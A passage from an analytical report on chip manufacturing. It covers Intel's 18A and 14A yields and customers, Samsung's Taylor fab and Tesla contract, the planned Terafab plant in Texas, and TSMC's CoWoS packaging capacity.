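D = −ln(0.70) / 1 ≈ 0.36 fatal flaws per cm²

An accelerator die of 8 cm² made on the same line would have a yield of exp(−8 × 0.36), about 6%. With roughly 65 such dies on a wafer, the fab would get about four good ones, compared with 29 at a defect density of 0.1. The answer changes a great deal with the assumed area:

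| Area of the die with a 70% yield | Implied flaws per cm² | Yield of an 8 cm² die |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cm² | 0.71 | 0.3% |
| 1 cm² | 0.36 | 6% |
| 2 cm² | 0.18 | 24% |
| 8 cm² | 0.045 | 70% |

The last row would be an excellent result, but one of the upper rows is much more likely because 18A's known products, Panther Lake and the Clearwater Forest server processor, use smaller dies that Intel joins together in the package.

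A common correction for the clustering of flaws is Y = (1 + A × D / α)^(−α), where a smaller α means more clustering. If α is 3, a plausible value, a 70% yield for a 1 cm² chip implies a yield of about 12% for an 8 cm² chip. Spare circuits would raise this further, but not enough to attract a customer with access to TSMC.

A customer with an 800 mm² accelerator could divide it into small tiles, test them, and join the good ones with EMIB, Intel's advanced packaging technology. At a 70% yield, eight 1 cm² tiles waste 30% of the silicon, while a single die of the same total area wastes 94% if defects affect each square centimetre independently. However, communication between tiles is slower and uses more power than communication within a single die. A 70% yield on small tiles may therefore be enough for Intel's own processors and some outside designs, but a company that needs a single 800 mm²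 die can learn very little from it.

Tom's Hardware's *Intel Foundry secures contract to build Microsoft's Maia 2* instead infers 18A's defect density from the reported order. If Intel is going to make Microsoft's AI chip on 18A and the chip keeps its very large dies, the defect density must be on course to fall low enough for dies that size. The inference is sound, but Intel never confirmed the order, and Microsoft might have split the chip into smaller pieces.

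Other companies' yield claims need the same treatment. TSMC's yield of close to 90% for its A14 test chip is not directly comparable with Intel's 70%, because it came from 256 megabits of SRAM, which would cover only about 7 mm² at the density of N2. On such a small area, a 90% yield is compatible with more than one fatal flaw per square centimetre. The result is a reasonable sign of progress two years before production, but it can't be used to predict the yield of an accelerator.

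### 14A and its customers

Intel is more open about defects on 14A, though it still gives no numbers. At a conference in August 2026, Zinsner said that defect density was below Intel's target for this point and was falling faster than on any earlier node. He compared it with 22 nm, one of the company's best nodes, from the early 2010s. Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected* points out that inspection equipment has improved since then, so Intel may not count the same things as defects now. A fast decline also doesn't show that a node has few defects, because one that starts with many can lose them quickly and still have too many. Several of the nodes between 22 nm and 14A went badly, so improving faster than they did is weak evidence that 14A is doing well.

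The design kits are firmer evidence because outsiders can use them. A process design kit (PDK) contains the transistor models and rules engineers need to design chips for a particular process. Intel released version 0.9 of the 14A kit in October 2026, on the schedule it gave in July. Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A moves closer to production as PDK 0.9 becomes available* reports that this version is based on measurements of real silicon, while earlier kits relied more on simulation, so customers can begin designing products with some confidence. Version 1.0, due in the first quarter of 2027, is supposed to confirm that the process is ready for volume manufacturing. Intel plans risk production of its own chips in the second half of 2027 and volume production in 2028.

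Intel's 14A is due in the same year as TSMC's A14. Intel expects 14A to be 15–20% faster than its previous node at the same power, or to use 25–35% less power at the same speed, according to 凤凰网's *英特尔14A制程计划公布* (2026), a Chinese news report. Each company measures gains from its own previous node, so the percentages do not show which new node will be better.

Very few buyers have committed to 14A. Intel will use it for a growing number of its own processors, and Tesla has confirmed it for the Terafab project. 凤凰网 lists Nvidia, Apple, Microsoft, AMD, Google and Qualcomm as companies that are reportedly evaluating it. Evaluation takes only a design kit, some test circuits and a team of engineers, and large chip companies do it partly to improve their bargaining position with TSMC. In April Tan expected the first design commitments between the second half of 2026 and the first half of 2027,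 so the lack of other committed customers in early December is not yet a failure. Timing may be a bigger problem. If C.C. Wei of TSMC is right that a complex chip takes two or three years to design for a new process, a customer that started with the October kit would be ready for volume production in late 2028 at the earliest.

For a while it was unclear whether Intel would go ahead with 14A. In October 2025 The Next Platform concluded that, if 14A attracted no outside customers, Intel was willing to keep its later server processors on 18A or buy the main dies from TSMC. In the second quarter of 2026 Intel committed fully to volume production of 14A in 2028. Tan attributed the decision to progress with outside customers and greater demand for Intel's own products. Intel has since removed a warning about 14A from the risks it lists in its regulatory filings, according to *Intel-Aktie*, an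 article on a German investor site.

### Who paid, and for what

Intel has raised money from a government, an AI chip company and the stock market in little more than a year. Its newest customer agreements came after this fundraising, and their value is unknown.

| Date | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Before August 2025 | CHIPS Act grants already received | $2.2 billion |
| August 2025 | SoftBank, the Japanese investment group | $2 billion |
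| August 2025 | US government, for a stake of about 10% | $8.9 billion |
| September 2025 | Nvidia | $5 billion |
| August 2026 | Public sale of new shares | $23 billion |
| November 2026 | Unnamed customer for 18A-P | undisclosed |
| November 2026 | Microsoft, for server processors and packaging | undisclosed |

The government's $8.9 billion, the figure in Intel's announcement, was mostly an old subsidy in a new form. It consisted of $5.7 billion in CHIPS Act grants that Intel had won but not yet received, and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military. Including the grants already paid, about $11 billion of the $41 billion in the table is plainly industrial policy. The government wanted an American company to make advanced chips in the United States, and would probably have wanted this without an AI boom.

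Nvidia funded its $5 billion investment in Intel with profits from AI accelerators. Under the accompanying agreement, Intel would design processors that connect to Nvidia's GPUs, but Nvidia did not commit to making anything in Intel's fabs. According to Mint, the investment came amid enthusiasm for American-made chips and for relying less on Taiwan. SoftBank's motives were also mixed, since it described its own purchase as a commitment to American chipmaking in its joint release with Intel (2025). By the end of September 2026, Nvidia had sold a quarter of its Intel shares, according to ABC Money's *Intel Lands First External Customer for Its 18A Chips* (2026).

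The largest sum came from ordinary investors, who were attracted mainly by AI. Intel (2026) attributed the timing of its August share sale to "unprecedented investment in AI compute". Strong demand allowed Intel to enlarge the offering from $15 billion to $20 billion, and the banks' option to buy another 31.6 million shares for $3 billion, or $95 each, brought the total to $23 billion (Intel, 2026).

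Intel sells few accelerators and benefits from AI spending mostly through sales of server CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run alongside them. According to IT之家's *英特尔 CFO：AI 智能体推动 CPU 需求增长*, Zinsner told a conference on 1 December that AI agents carrying out multi-step tasks need CPUs to schedule the work, call other programs and handle data. Revenue from Intel's data-centre and AI division rose 78% in the third quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, to $7.3 billion. Intel's description of itself suggests a larger gain from AI. It said in July that "AI-driven businesses" provided about 70% of its revenue, or some $11 billion in the second quarter, but the data-centre division's total was only $6.3 billion. Roughly $5 billion or more must have come from elsewhere, most of it probably from laptops with a built-in AI circuit, which many people would have bought anyway.

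Much of the CPU demand is also for chips made with older technology. Intel uses Intel 3, an earlier node from Gelsinger's plan, to make Granite Rapids, its highest-revenue server processor in the third quarter. MarketBeat's *Intel Sees Data Center Chip Shortage Lasting Into 2027 Despite Capacity Push* reports that Intel intends to more than double Granite Rapids capacity in 2027, mainly by nearly doubling wafer output in Ireland, and will still fall short of demand. AI spending is therefore increasing Intel's chip output, but largely on a node that 18A has already surpassed.

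The boom has also changed Intel's spending. In January it expected capital expenditure to stay flat or fall in 2026. By July it expected to spend more than $20 billion that year and significantly more in 2027. Its operations generated about $13 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026, so Intel, unlike TSMC, needs outside money to expand. By December it had more than $50 billion in cash, and Zinsner said that some potential foundry customers were considering prepayments or an equity stake to secure capacity, according to Shilov (2026), in *Intel Foundry customers mulling equity investments, CFO reveals*. He named no customer and announced no contract.

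### The November customers

The 18A-P agreement is the first sign that an outside company will pay for wafers on the new process. 18A-P is a refinement of 18A that runs 9% faster at the same power, or uses 18% less power at the same speed, and keeps designs compatible with 18A. It entered risk production in June 2026. Tan announced the customer in the same speech as the 70% yield. *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Intel has not disclosed the customer's name, the size of the order or the expected revenue. ABC Money notes that Intel did not put the news in a press release or a regulatory filing.

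It may not be the first. Microsoft said in 2024 that it would use 18A for one of its chips, and trade reports in October 2025 identified its AI accelerator as an 18A product. If the unnamed customer is Microsoft, Intel has announced an old deal again. If it is another company, Microsoft had apparently still not signed an order more than two years after its 2024 announcement.

On the day of Tan's speech, Intel did name Microsoft as the customer in a separate agreement, which covers several years' supply of Xeon server processors and the use of Intel's EMIB packaging in Microsoft's own data-centre chips. The agreement is solid evidence of demand for Intel's CPUs and packaging. It is no evidence of demand for 18A as a foundry process, because Intel did not say who would manufacture the dies that EMIB will join.

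Tan explained the 18A-P order by stressing "resilient supply", which to an American audience means production outside Taiwan. Ben Bajarin of the research firm Creative Strategies instead told CNBC, according to Mint, that Amazon, Microsoft and Google were struggling to get capacity at TSMC for their own CPUs. An order at Intel can address both problems. Concern about Taiwan predates the AI boom by years, but in that time it led to statements of support and few wafer orders. The shortage at TSMC is newer and gives companies a stronger reason to redesign a chip for a second supplier. AI demand therefore probably had more to do with the order's timing than concern about Taiwan did, although nobody outside the deal can check this without knowing the customer.

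### Recovery or ordinary improvement

Intel's share price is a poor guide to the state of its factories. It rose about fivefold in the year before the August sale, then fell by more than half between the end of September and mid-November. Shares sold at $95 in August closed at $57.45 just after the customer announcement, even after rising about 5% that day.

The biggest fall in Intel's share price followed a weak revenue forecast on 29 October. NDTV Profit's *Intel Shares Plunge After PC Slump, Supply Snags Hurt Outlook* attributes the forecast to a slump in PC sales and shortages of data-centre components. An explosion at an Intel fab in Israel had also killed two workers and would cost about $600 million in revenue over two quarters, according to IBTimes UK's *Intel Stock Sinks Over 20% as Chipmaker Warns PC Slowdown Will Persist* (2026). These problems were unrelated to 18A, but AI contributed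 indirectly because much of the memory PC makers need now goes to data centres, making it scarce and expensive. The AI boom therefore raises Intel's sales of server processors while reducing its sales of laptop processors.

Revenue from outside customers is a better test of the foundry. It rose from $174 million in the first quarter of 2026 to $293 million in the second, but that was only 5% of the foundry division's $5.8 billion in revenue. Nearly all the rest came from Intel's own product divisions. The foundry still lost $2.1 billion in the second quarter, $348 million less than in the first.

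The improvement on 18A seems real, but AI spending contributed little to the technology. Intel put 18A on its public roadmap in July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, and aimed for early 2025. Volume production began several months late, in the second half of 2025. An Intel executive told Moor Insights & Strategy that customers' demands had brought some performance thresholds forward by up to three years, and that Moore's Law, the long-running trend towards more transistors per chip, was speeding up. The firm quotes no date that contradicts the timeline above. Customers may well want faster chips sooner, but Intel's own nodes have not arrived sooner.

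The case that AI caused a change is stronger for 14A. Moor Insights & Strategy describes the 2028 date for volume production as earlier than Intel had previously indicated. More importantly, Intel went from treating the node as optional to ordering tools for it within a year, persuaded by demand that came largely from AI data centres. Research on 14A was under way before Tan arrived, so the node isn't a product of the boom. But Intel might have abandoned it, and it now has a budget. Intel's own processors can fill some of its capacity if the companies evaluating it never place an order.

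## Samsung's Texas plant and Terafab: when a chip buyer pays for the factory

Tesla is the only confirmed outside user of Intel's 14A node, which it wants to use at a planned factory called Terafab. Tesla and SpaceX, both run by Elon Musk, plan to build Terafab in Grimes County, Texas. Tesla also signed a more conventional contract in 2025 to buy chips from Samsung's delayed fab in Taylor, near Austin. Samsung pays for the building and machines at Taylor, whereas Musk's companies would have to find the money for Terafab and learn how to make chips.

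### A customer for Taylor

Samsung began building at Taylor in 2022 and planned to open the fab in the second half of 2024, but it is now about two years late. The Tribune's *Samsungs US chip plant nears trial run in December* reports that trial runs may start in mid-to-late December 2026, with mass production in 2027. Samsung's contract with Tesla is worth $16.5 billion and runs until 2033, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Sets Taylor Fab 1 Start by End of 2026*. The contract covers AI6, a Tesla-designed processor that Samsung will make on a 2 nm process from the second half of 2027.

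Taylor may make another Tesla chip first: Samsung's version of AI5, which is for self-driving systems. In July, an engineer at Samsung's foundry wrote on LinkedIn that the chip had reached tape-out, when a finished design goes to manufacturing, and that Taylor would make it on the 2 nm process. He deleted the post after the press noticed it, according to *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip* (Nam, 2026).

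The $16.5 billion contract is worth almost as much as Samsung has invested in the fab, which is more than $17 billion. The revenue must also cover materials, electricity and wages, so it won't pay for the whole fab. Spread evenly from mid-2027 to the end of 2033, the contract is worth about $2.5 billion a year. 鲍's *三星电子2纳米良率接近60%，剑指台积电力争科技巨头订单* gives TSMC's price per wafer as about $30,000 at 2 nm and $20,000 at 3 nm. If Samsung charges a price in that range, the contract buys 7,000 to 11,000 wafers a month.

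Tesla's contract alone could fill at least half the fab, by a rough calculation from a published cost estimate. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks* puts a 2 nm-class module that starts 20,000 wafers a month at $25 billion to $35 billion, or $1.25 billion to $1.75 billion for every 1,000 wafers of monthly capacity. At that rate, $17 billion buys 10,000 to 14,000 wafers a month. EconoTimes reports that customers have taken all of the fab's planned capacity.

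Before Tesla was involved, the CHIPS Act gave Samsung up to $4.745 billion in direct funding for its Texas plans, which exceed $37 billion, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Texas added $250 million in September 2025 (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Announces Texas Semiconductor Innovation Fund Grant To Samsung Austin Semiconductor*, 2025). AI demand therefore did not cause Samsung to start the fab, but it was probably a major reason Samsung finished it. As late as April 2026, DIGITIMES reported that Samsung had no 2 nm orders from Apple, Nvidia or AMD, and that Qualcomm was leaning towards TSMC. Without Tesla, Samsung would have had little reason to equip the fab.

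Samsung has since gained more AI customers. AI and other high-performance computing provided over 30% of its foundry revenue in 2026, up from the high teens in 2025. In October, Samsung told investors that its number of 2 nm projects would more than double this year and that demand for its processes at 8 nm and below would far exceed capacity in 2027, according to 이, in *삼성 파운드리 "내년 8나노 이하 가동률 100% 넘는다"*. A second Taylor fab, due to start production in 2030, reportedly has enough orders from AMD and Nvidia to fill it. It would make base dies, the logic layer at the bottom of an HBM stack. Samsung has not confirmed the orders, and its 2024 agreement with the US government already included two fabs at Taylor, so demand for AI chips may have affected what the second fab will make more than whether it gets built.

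### Samsung's 2 nm yields

Samsung has not published yields for SF2, its first 2 nm process, and the figures reported by industry sources in South Korea conflict. 鲍 cites a report in the newspaper ChosunBiz that yield rose from about 30% in mid-2025 to the 50s in January 2026, about 55% in August and nearly 60% in late September. But DIGITIMES had already reported a yield above 60% in March, up from around 20% in the second half of 2025. Longport's *Samsung Advances Leading-Edge Process Technology* describes a similar figure as a peak, which may explain the difference, because a company's best wafers can have much higher yields than its average.

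The share of dies that can be sold is lower, and may matter more to a customer. *Samsung 2nm yield hits 55% but remains below mass production goal* (Gülen, 2026) reports that only about 40% were sellable in April, after losses in packaging and sorting by performance. DIGITIMES put TSMC's 2 nm yields at 60% to 70% that month, so by September Samsung had roughly reached the bottom of TSMC's April range. This is good progress for a process that was at 20% or 30% a year earlier.

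Samsung's first volume product on SF2 was the Exynos 2600, a phone processor made at Hwaseong in South Korea. If the 60% yield is for a 1 cm² die, the simple yield formula predicts about 13% for a 4 cm² die made on the same line, or somewhat more if flaws cluster. If AI6 is much larger than a phone chip, Samsung therefore has further to go than "nearly 60%" suggests. It must also reach the same yield in Texas, with new machines and many new employees. TSMC managed this in Arizona, but with a process it had already run for years in Taiwan.

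Power is another weakness. In some tests the Exynos 2600 used more power than Qualcomm's latest chip for the same task, a serious fault in a process meant for battery-powered cars and robots. According to 鲍, Samsung's engineers have turned to power and heat now that yields are steadier. The second version of the process, SF2P, should be 12% faster, use 25% less power and take up 8% less area. Samsung is also tailoring a variant called SF2T to AI6. The Tesla contract has thus influenced the details of the process, but Samsung was already preparing SF2 for its own phones.

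### Musk's reasons for building a fab

Musk offered Samsung a long-term commitment to buy memory chips and help with financing new factories, but Samsung declined both, according to a portfolio manager at the investment firm Capital Group cited by EconoTimes. This is an investor's account, and Samsung's may differ. The refusal would make sense, because a chipmaker that can sell everything it makes at rising prices has little need for a customer's money and may not want to give that customer a claim on its output.

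Musk announced Terafab in March 2026. It would make logic and memory chips, package them and test them on one site, whereas chip companies normally use separate plants. Its chips would go into Tesla's Optimus humanoid robots and Cybercab self-driving taxis, and into data centres SpaceX wants to put in orbit. In a presentation quoted by NTN24's *¿Qué es Terafab?*, Musk said his companies would either build Terafab or not have the chips. According to S&P Global, he acknowledged Samsung, TSMC and Micron as suppliers but said Tesla and SpaceX would need more chips than the world makes. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon's Terafab Is Moving at "Light Speed"* (2026) reports his estimate that existing fabs could meet about 2% of the two companies' eventual needs.

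The shortage Musk describes is real. TSMC has turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom, and Samsung's first Taylor fab is fully booked before it opens. How much Musk's companies will need is less certain. SpaceX talks of more than one terawatt of computing hardware a year, but neither company has said when demand will reach that level, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape*. Krish Sankar, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, estimates that a terawatt is about 50 times what the entire industry will install in 2026. This matches Musk's figure of 2%, so his calculation is right if his companies do need a terawatt. But most of that demand depends on robots and orbital data centres that hardly anyone has bought yet.

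### What SpaceX, Tesla and Intel have committed

In its May filing for a stock market listing, SpaceX was much more cautious than Musk. It described only "a general framework" with Tesla, with timelines, milestones and spending left to later agreements. It also warned that neither Tesla nor Intel was obliged to stay in the project, according to Electrek (2026). Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, a July comparison of the companies' regulatory filings, counted 51 mentions of Terafab in SpaceX's final prospectus. Tesla had not used the name in any filing since the March announcement, and Intel had mentioned it in one line of an earnings release.

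In June, Grimes County's commissioners voted 4–1 for a tax abatement on SpaceX's proposed $55 billion Terafab project, according to Texas Border Business' *SpaceX’s Proposed $55 Billion Terafab Project Moves Forward in Texas*. *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County* (2026), from the Office of the Texas Governor, puts the first phase at more than $16.8 billion, with 3,000 jobs and a $30 million state grant. The grant is about 0.2% of the first phase's cost, so public subsidy matters far less here than at Taylor, even with the tax breaks. Later phases could take the total to $119 billion. Construction began in October, and it was the largest non-residential building project to start in the United States that month, according to Dodge Construction Network data cited by the Hungarian news site Origo.

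Intel joined Terafab in April. SpaceX expects it to contribute expertise in chip design, manufacturing and advanced packaging, and the first phase is likely to use Intel's 14A process. It is less clear who would operate that process. The Standard's *SpaceX targets in house GPUs* reported that either Intel or Terafab's developers might handle the fabrication technology. Intel could license the process, send engineers or run the line itself, and how much Musk's companies would have to learn depends heavily on which it does.

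### What the money would buy

Sankar's estimate of the cost of new capacity is much lower than the one from Tom's Hardware. LaPedus, in *Foundryecosystem Report*, quotes Sankar's calculation that $55 billion, made up of $35 billion for construction and $20 billion for tools, would provide capacity for about 50,000 logic wafers and 100,000 DRAM wafers a month. If logic and DRAM each take half of the total, 1,000 wafers of monthly capacity cost about $550 million for logic and $275 million for DRAM. The table applies both estimates to the sums announced or discussed for Terafab. The Tom's Hardware figures are based on all the money going to logic.

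| Money | Logic wafers a month (Tom's Hardware) | Logic and DRAM wafers a month (Sankar) |
|---|---|---|
| $16.8 billion | 10,000–13,000 | 46,000 |
| $55 billion | 31,000–44,000 | 150,000 |
| $119 billion | 68,000–95,000 | 325,000 |

The first phase would therefore be a small fab by the standards of TSMC, which was making up to 175,000 N3 wafers a month by June 2026.

Terafab's long-term aim is far larger. Its buyers have informally told equipment makers that they want to make 1 million wafers a month after 2032, about 700,000 for memory and more than 300,000 for logic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032*. Tom's Hardware's cost estimate implies that 300,000 logic wafers a month would need 15 modules costing $375 billion to $525 billion. Over six years, the yearly cost would be at least as much as TSMC's record 2026 budget, not counting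 the memory factories.

Sankar's lower estimates come to about $360 billion, with about $165 billion for logic and $193 billion for memory. He puts the tools alone, without buildings, at $130 billion, which is more than the $119 billion in the planning documents. The million-wafer target and the $119 billion figure come from different sources, and nobody has promised to meet the target for that amount or said who would pay the difference.

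Terafab's memory target, about 70% of its planned 1 million wafers a month, would roughly match Samsung's DRAM capacity, which was an estimated 650,000 to 700,000 wafers a month last year. Samsung took decades to build that capacity, and Terafab, a newcomer, would match it in about six years. The comparison is rough because some of Terafab's memory might be NAND flash, which stores files and keeps its contents without power. Terafab has named no partner for memory, and Intel's logic processes aren't designed to make it, so most of the planned wafers have no known manufacturing process.

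Sankar estimates that a terawatt a year of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems would take about 3.5 million wafers a month for processors and 10 million for HBM, along with about $1.5 trillion of tools. Terafab at its full size of a million wafers a month would supply around 7% of those wafers. Chips without HBM would need fewer wafers, but Terafab still could not make enough. Sankar called his calculation a "thought experiment", not a forecast. LaPedus, who writes about the foundry industry, said none of the figures were realistic and advised suppliers to get a clearer picture before accepting equipment orders.

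### Two years from bare ground

Terafab's schedule begins with a research site near Tesla's Austin plant. The site should produce a working SRAM test chip around May or June 2027. Chipmakers usually start with SRAM because it repeats one small cell millions of times, so engineers can tell from a failed bit where to look for the flaw. Volume production should follow in the second half of 2028. Musk has called these dates "very aggressive" and said he puts "big error bars" on them.

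Three other Texas fabs show how aggressive they are. Two belong to Samsung, and TSMC has proposed the third for Brazos County, next to Grimes County.

| Fab | Start of construction | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung, Taylor 1 | 2022 | 2027 |
| Samsung, Taylor 2 | November 2026 | 2030 |
| TSMC, Brazos County (proposed) | 2027 | 2031 |
| Terafab, first phase | October 2026 | Second half of 2028 |

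Samsung and TSMC may be building more slowly than they could. Taylor 1 had to wait for customers, and TSMC has not committed to the Brazos County site. Even so, Terafab would have to be much faster than two experienced manufacturers, and start volume production in about the time that TSMC's C.C. Wei allows for construction alone.

Terafab's schedule leaves little time to learn from its test chip. TSMC's A14 test chip was working well about two years before planned volume production, while Terafab aims to have its first test chip little more than a year before. Using Intel's 14A process would save years of research, but Intel's own volume production on 14A also starts in 2028, so Terafab would be copying a process that Intel was still learning to run.

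Musk's answer is to learn faster. Tesla and SpaceX plan to make and test about ten chips a year at the research site, an approach that ITHome's *马斯克半导体工厂 Terafab 规划曝光，存储芯片产能直接对标三星* compares to building rockets. Engineers would repeatedly test a chip, change the mask and make a new version. Quick cycles should help with design mistakes and badly chosen settings. They help less with rare, random flaws, because engineers find those by running many wafers through the same line, and a small research site doesn't run that many. Samsung, which has made chips for decades, still needed more than a year to raise SF2's yield from about 30% to nearly 60%.

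The Japanese start-up Rapidus gives some idea of how long a newcomer takes. It was founded in 2022 with government support and help from IBM, and is aiming for 2 nm production in 2027. James (2026), in *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*, reports that it has EUV lithography running, a working 2 nm prototype and about 60 potential customers, but nobody has committed to buying in volume. A working prototype also doesn't guarantee a good yield. Terafab has the advantage that its owners would buy everything it made, but Rapidus had a research partner with a 2 nm design from the beginning.

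Terafab also has to compete with other fabs for machines and staff. Its buyers visited Japan to look for tools and asked some suppliers to deliver within months, while 24/7 Wall St. points out that the main toolmakers receive orders years in advance. Many suppliers were sceptical in March, but Tom's Hardware reports that more of them now see a real business opportunity as orders come in. Staff may be harder to get than machines. Samsung is hiring engineers for etching, wiring and ion implantation at Taylor, along with instructors to train them. Terafab will fill its 3,000 jobs from much the same pool of people, as will TSMC if its site goes ahead.

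### Who would run it

TSMC could supply the experience Musk's companies lack. In October, Wei confirmed that TSMC was discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab. He said different arrangements were possible, "but the fab has to be run by TSMC" (Zhang, 2026, *TSMC Weighs Texas Expansion, Confirms Talks With Musk’s Terafab*). Eight days earlier, Musk had said his companies would build and operate Terafab, and that TSMC might sublease part of the complex but would have no larger role.

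The two positions are compatible if TSMC takes a building on the site, installs its own machines and runs it for its own customers, while Musk's companies operate the rest. TSMC might then get a finished shell in Texas sooner than under its own plan for Brazos County, and more American wafers would come from an experienced manufacturer. Musk's companies would have a tenant to share the costs and perhaps better access to TSMC's chips, but they would still have to learn to run their own lines.

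## Advanced packaging: building chips larger than one exposure allows

Wafers made in Texas or Arizona need several more steps to become accelerators. TSMC flies its Arizona wafers to Taiwan for the last steps because all its packaging lines are there, according to TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS*. In late 2024, those lines became the first part of the supply chain to limit AI chip production. Spending eased the shortage during 2025, but demand has since caught up with supply again.

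### How CoWoS joins the dies

In an ordinary package, a die sits face down on a substrate and connects to it through solder bumps 100 micrometres (µm) or more apart. This is enough for a simple processor, but an HBM4 stack, the kind of memory Rubin uses, has 2,048 data lines that must reach the processor along a side about 11 mm long. That is nearly 190 lines per millimetre, before counting power and control signals. The lines and gaps in an ordinary substrate are each roughly 10 µm wide, so one wiring layer fits about 50 lines per millimetre. Engineers could send the data faster over fewer lines, but each bit would then take more energy.

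CoWoS stands for "chip on wafer on substrate", which is also the order of assembly. TSMC first makes the interposer on a separate silicon wafer. This wafer has no transistors, only very fine wires and vertical copper connections through the silicon, called through-silicon vias. Meanwhile the fab tests the logic dies, cuts them out and discards the faulty ones. A machine places the good dies and the finished HBM stacks side by side on the interposer wafer, where bumps about 40 µm apart connect them to the wires below. TSMC then fills the gaps with resin, grinds the back of the wafer until the vias appear, cuts the wafer into units and attaches each one to a substrate.

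The interposer can be larger than the reticle limit because its wires are coarse enough for a lithography machine to join the patterns of neighbouring exposures. The basic version, CoWoS-S, reaches about 3.3 reticles, according to 陳 in *SemiAnalysis：谷歌下一代TPU棄用台積電CoWoS 轉投英特爾EMIB-T封裝*. Nvidia's Blackwell uses CoWoS-L, which replaces the single slice of silicon with an organic layer containing small pieces of silicon where the wiring must be dense.

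### The first bottleneck

At the end of 2023 TSMC could process only 13,000 to 16,000 CoWoS wafers a month. Capacity rose to between 35,000 and 40,000 over the next year, but Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used 98% of it in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then added lines faster than the four designers could fill them, and their share fell to between 83% and 86% for the rest of 2025. By the end of that year capacity had reached 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month.

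AI spending is the obvious cause of CoWoS's growth, since AI accelerators account for nearly all of its use. The four designers' spending on CoWoS rose from $4.0 billion in 2024 to $8.3 billion in 2025. In both years they spent more on it than on the logic wafers for their dies, which cost $3.1 billion in 2024 and $7.0 billion in 2025.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes how memory became the tightest constraint once packaging supply eased. Advanced logic was less of a constraint in both years, but it became a greater one in 2026, when Rubin's move to N3 added to demand for TSMC's fullest node.

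Epoch AI estimates that the four designers took over 90% of the world's CoWoS and HBM supply in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. A fuller version of the model gives 87% for CoWoS, 90% for HBM and 10% for logic. Epoch AI infers from revenue how many accelerators each company sold, then adds chips built but not yet sold. It multiplies these numbers by what each chip contains, allowing for dies and packages that fail, and shifts the result back by eight to ten weeks because a chip uses factory capacity before it appears in sales. It then divides by total supply and repeats the calculation many times with inputs drawn from plausible ranges.

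The least certain input to Epoch AI's estimates is CoWoS capacity, which TSMC doesn't publish. Epoch AI draws a straight line between analysts' year-end estimates, so a share for a single quarter could easily be off by several percentage points. The annual figures are more reliable. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, close to JP Morgan's 192,000, but JP Morgan's figure for Google's chips in 2025 is nearly a fifth higher than Epoch AI's.

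AI's 90% share of CoWoS is weak evidence of a shortage by itself. CoWoS exists almost entirely for AI, so AI companies would take most of it even if some lines stood idle. AI's 12% share of logic is more informative. In 2025, a designer who needed more logic wafers could outbid phone and laptop companies for the other 88%, but one who needed more packaging could only outbid other AI companies or wait for new lines.

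### Why packaging lines go up faster than fabs

CoWoS capacity grew nearly fivefold in the two years to the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that global output of 3 nm and 5 nm wafers grew about 2.3-fold from early 2024 to late 2025.

Packaging lines are quicker to build because the features they make are much larger. Older lithography machines can print an interposer's wires, so a line needs no EUV. Wafers also go through far fewer steps because the line makes no transistors. A line can also go into an old building. Jacobs reports in *Intel is in talks with Google and Amazon to power AI chips* that Intel put packaging lines into a New Mexico fab that had sat idle for years. Packaging companies such as Amkor can also take over some of the work.

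Packaging machines used to arrive within three to six months of being ordered, but Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* puts the wait at up to eight months by October 2026. TSMC had reportedly stopped negotiating the price of this year's tools in order to get them on time. Testing also takes longer with each GPU generation. A Blackwell GPU needs three to four times as long on the test machines as its predecessor, and Rubin may need seven times as long. 张 reports that Wei said in October that demand for CoWoS still exceeded supply, although TSMC adds a great deal of capacity every year.

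TSMC expects its CoWoS and die-stacking capacity to grow by more than 80% a year through 2027 (Chang and Chao, 2026, *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium*). Estimates of CoWoS capacity vary. Tom's Hardware cites just over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and a target of 227,000 in 2027, while TecnoAndroid relays Taiwanese press reports of 130,000 at the end of 2026 and 260,000 at the end of 2028.

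Accelerator output will also grow more slowly than wafer capacity, because interposers are getting larger. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 707 cm². TSMC's largest current interposer, at 5.5 reticles, takes up 47 cm², so a wafer holds at most 14. A 14-reticle interposer takes up 120 cm², so a wafer holds at most five. TSMC will need nearly three times as many wafers to make the same number of the larger packages.

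### From 5.5 reticles to 40

TSMC published its latest packaging plans in April 2026. The table adds details from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*.

| Size in reticles | Production | What fits |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 2026 | Up to 12 HBM stacks |
| 9.5 | 2027 | 12 stacks of a later HBM generation, on a 120 × 150 mm substrate |
| 14 | 2028 | About 10 large compute dies and 20 HBM stacks |
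| More than 14 | 2029 | Up to 24 HBM stacks |
| 40 (SoW-X) | 2029 | A system the size of a wafer |

SoW-X stands for "System-on-Wafer". Forty reticles come to about 343 cm², nearly half the area of a 300 mm wafer. The start-up Cerebras already sells a wafer-sized processor, but it is a single piece of silicon, whereas SoW-X joins many separate dies.

Designers can also stack dies on top of each other. In TSMC's SoIC process, copper pads on one die bond directly to copper pads on another, without solder bumps. When the wired sides of the dies face each other, a signal travels only a few micrometres between them. TSMC plans to stack A14 dies on A14 dies from 2029, with 1.8 times as many connections per unit of area as in its stacks of N2 dies. Stacking makes cooling harder, because heat from one die has to pass through the other to reach the cooler.

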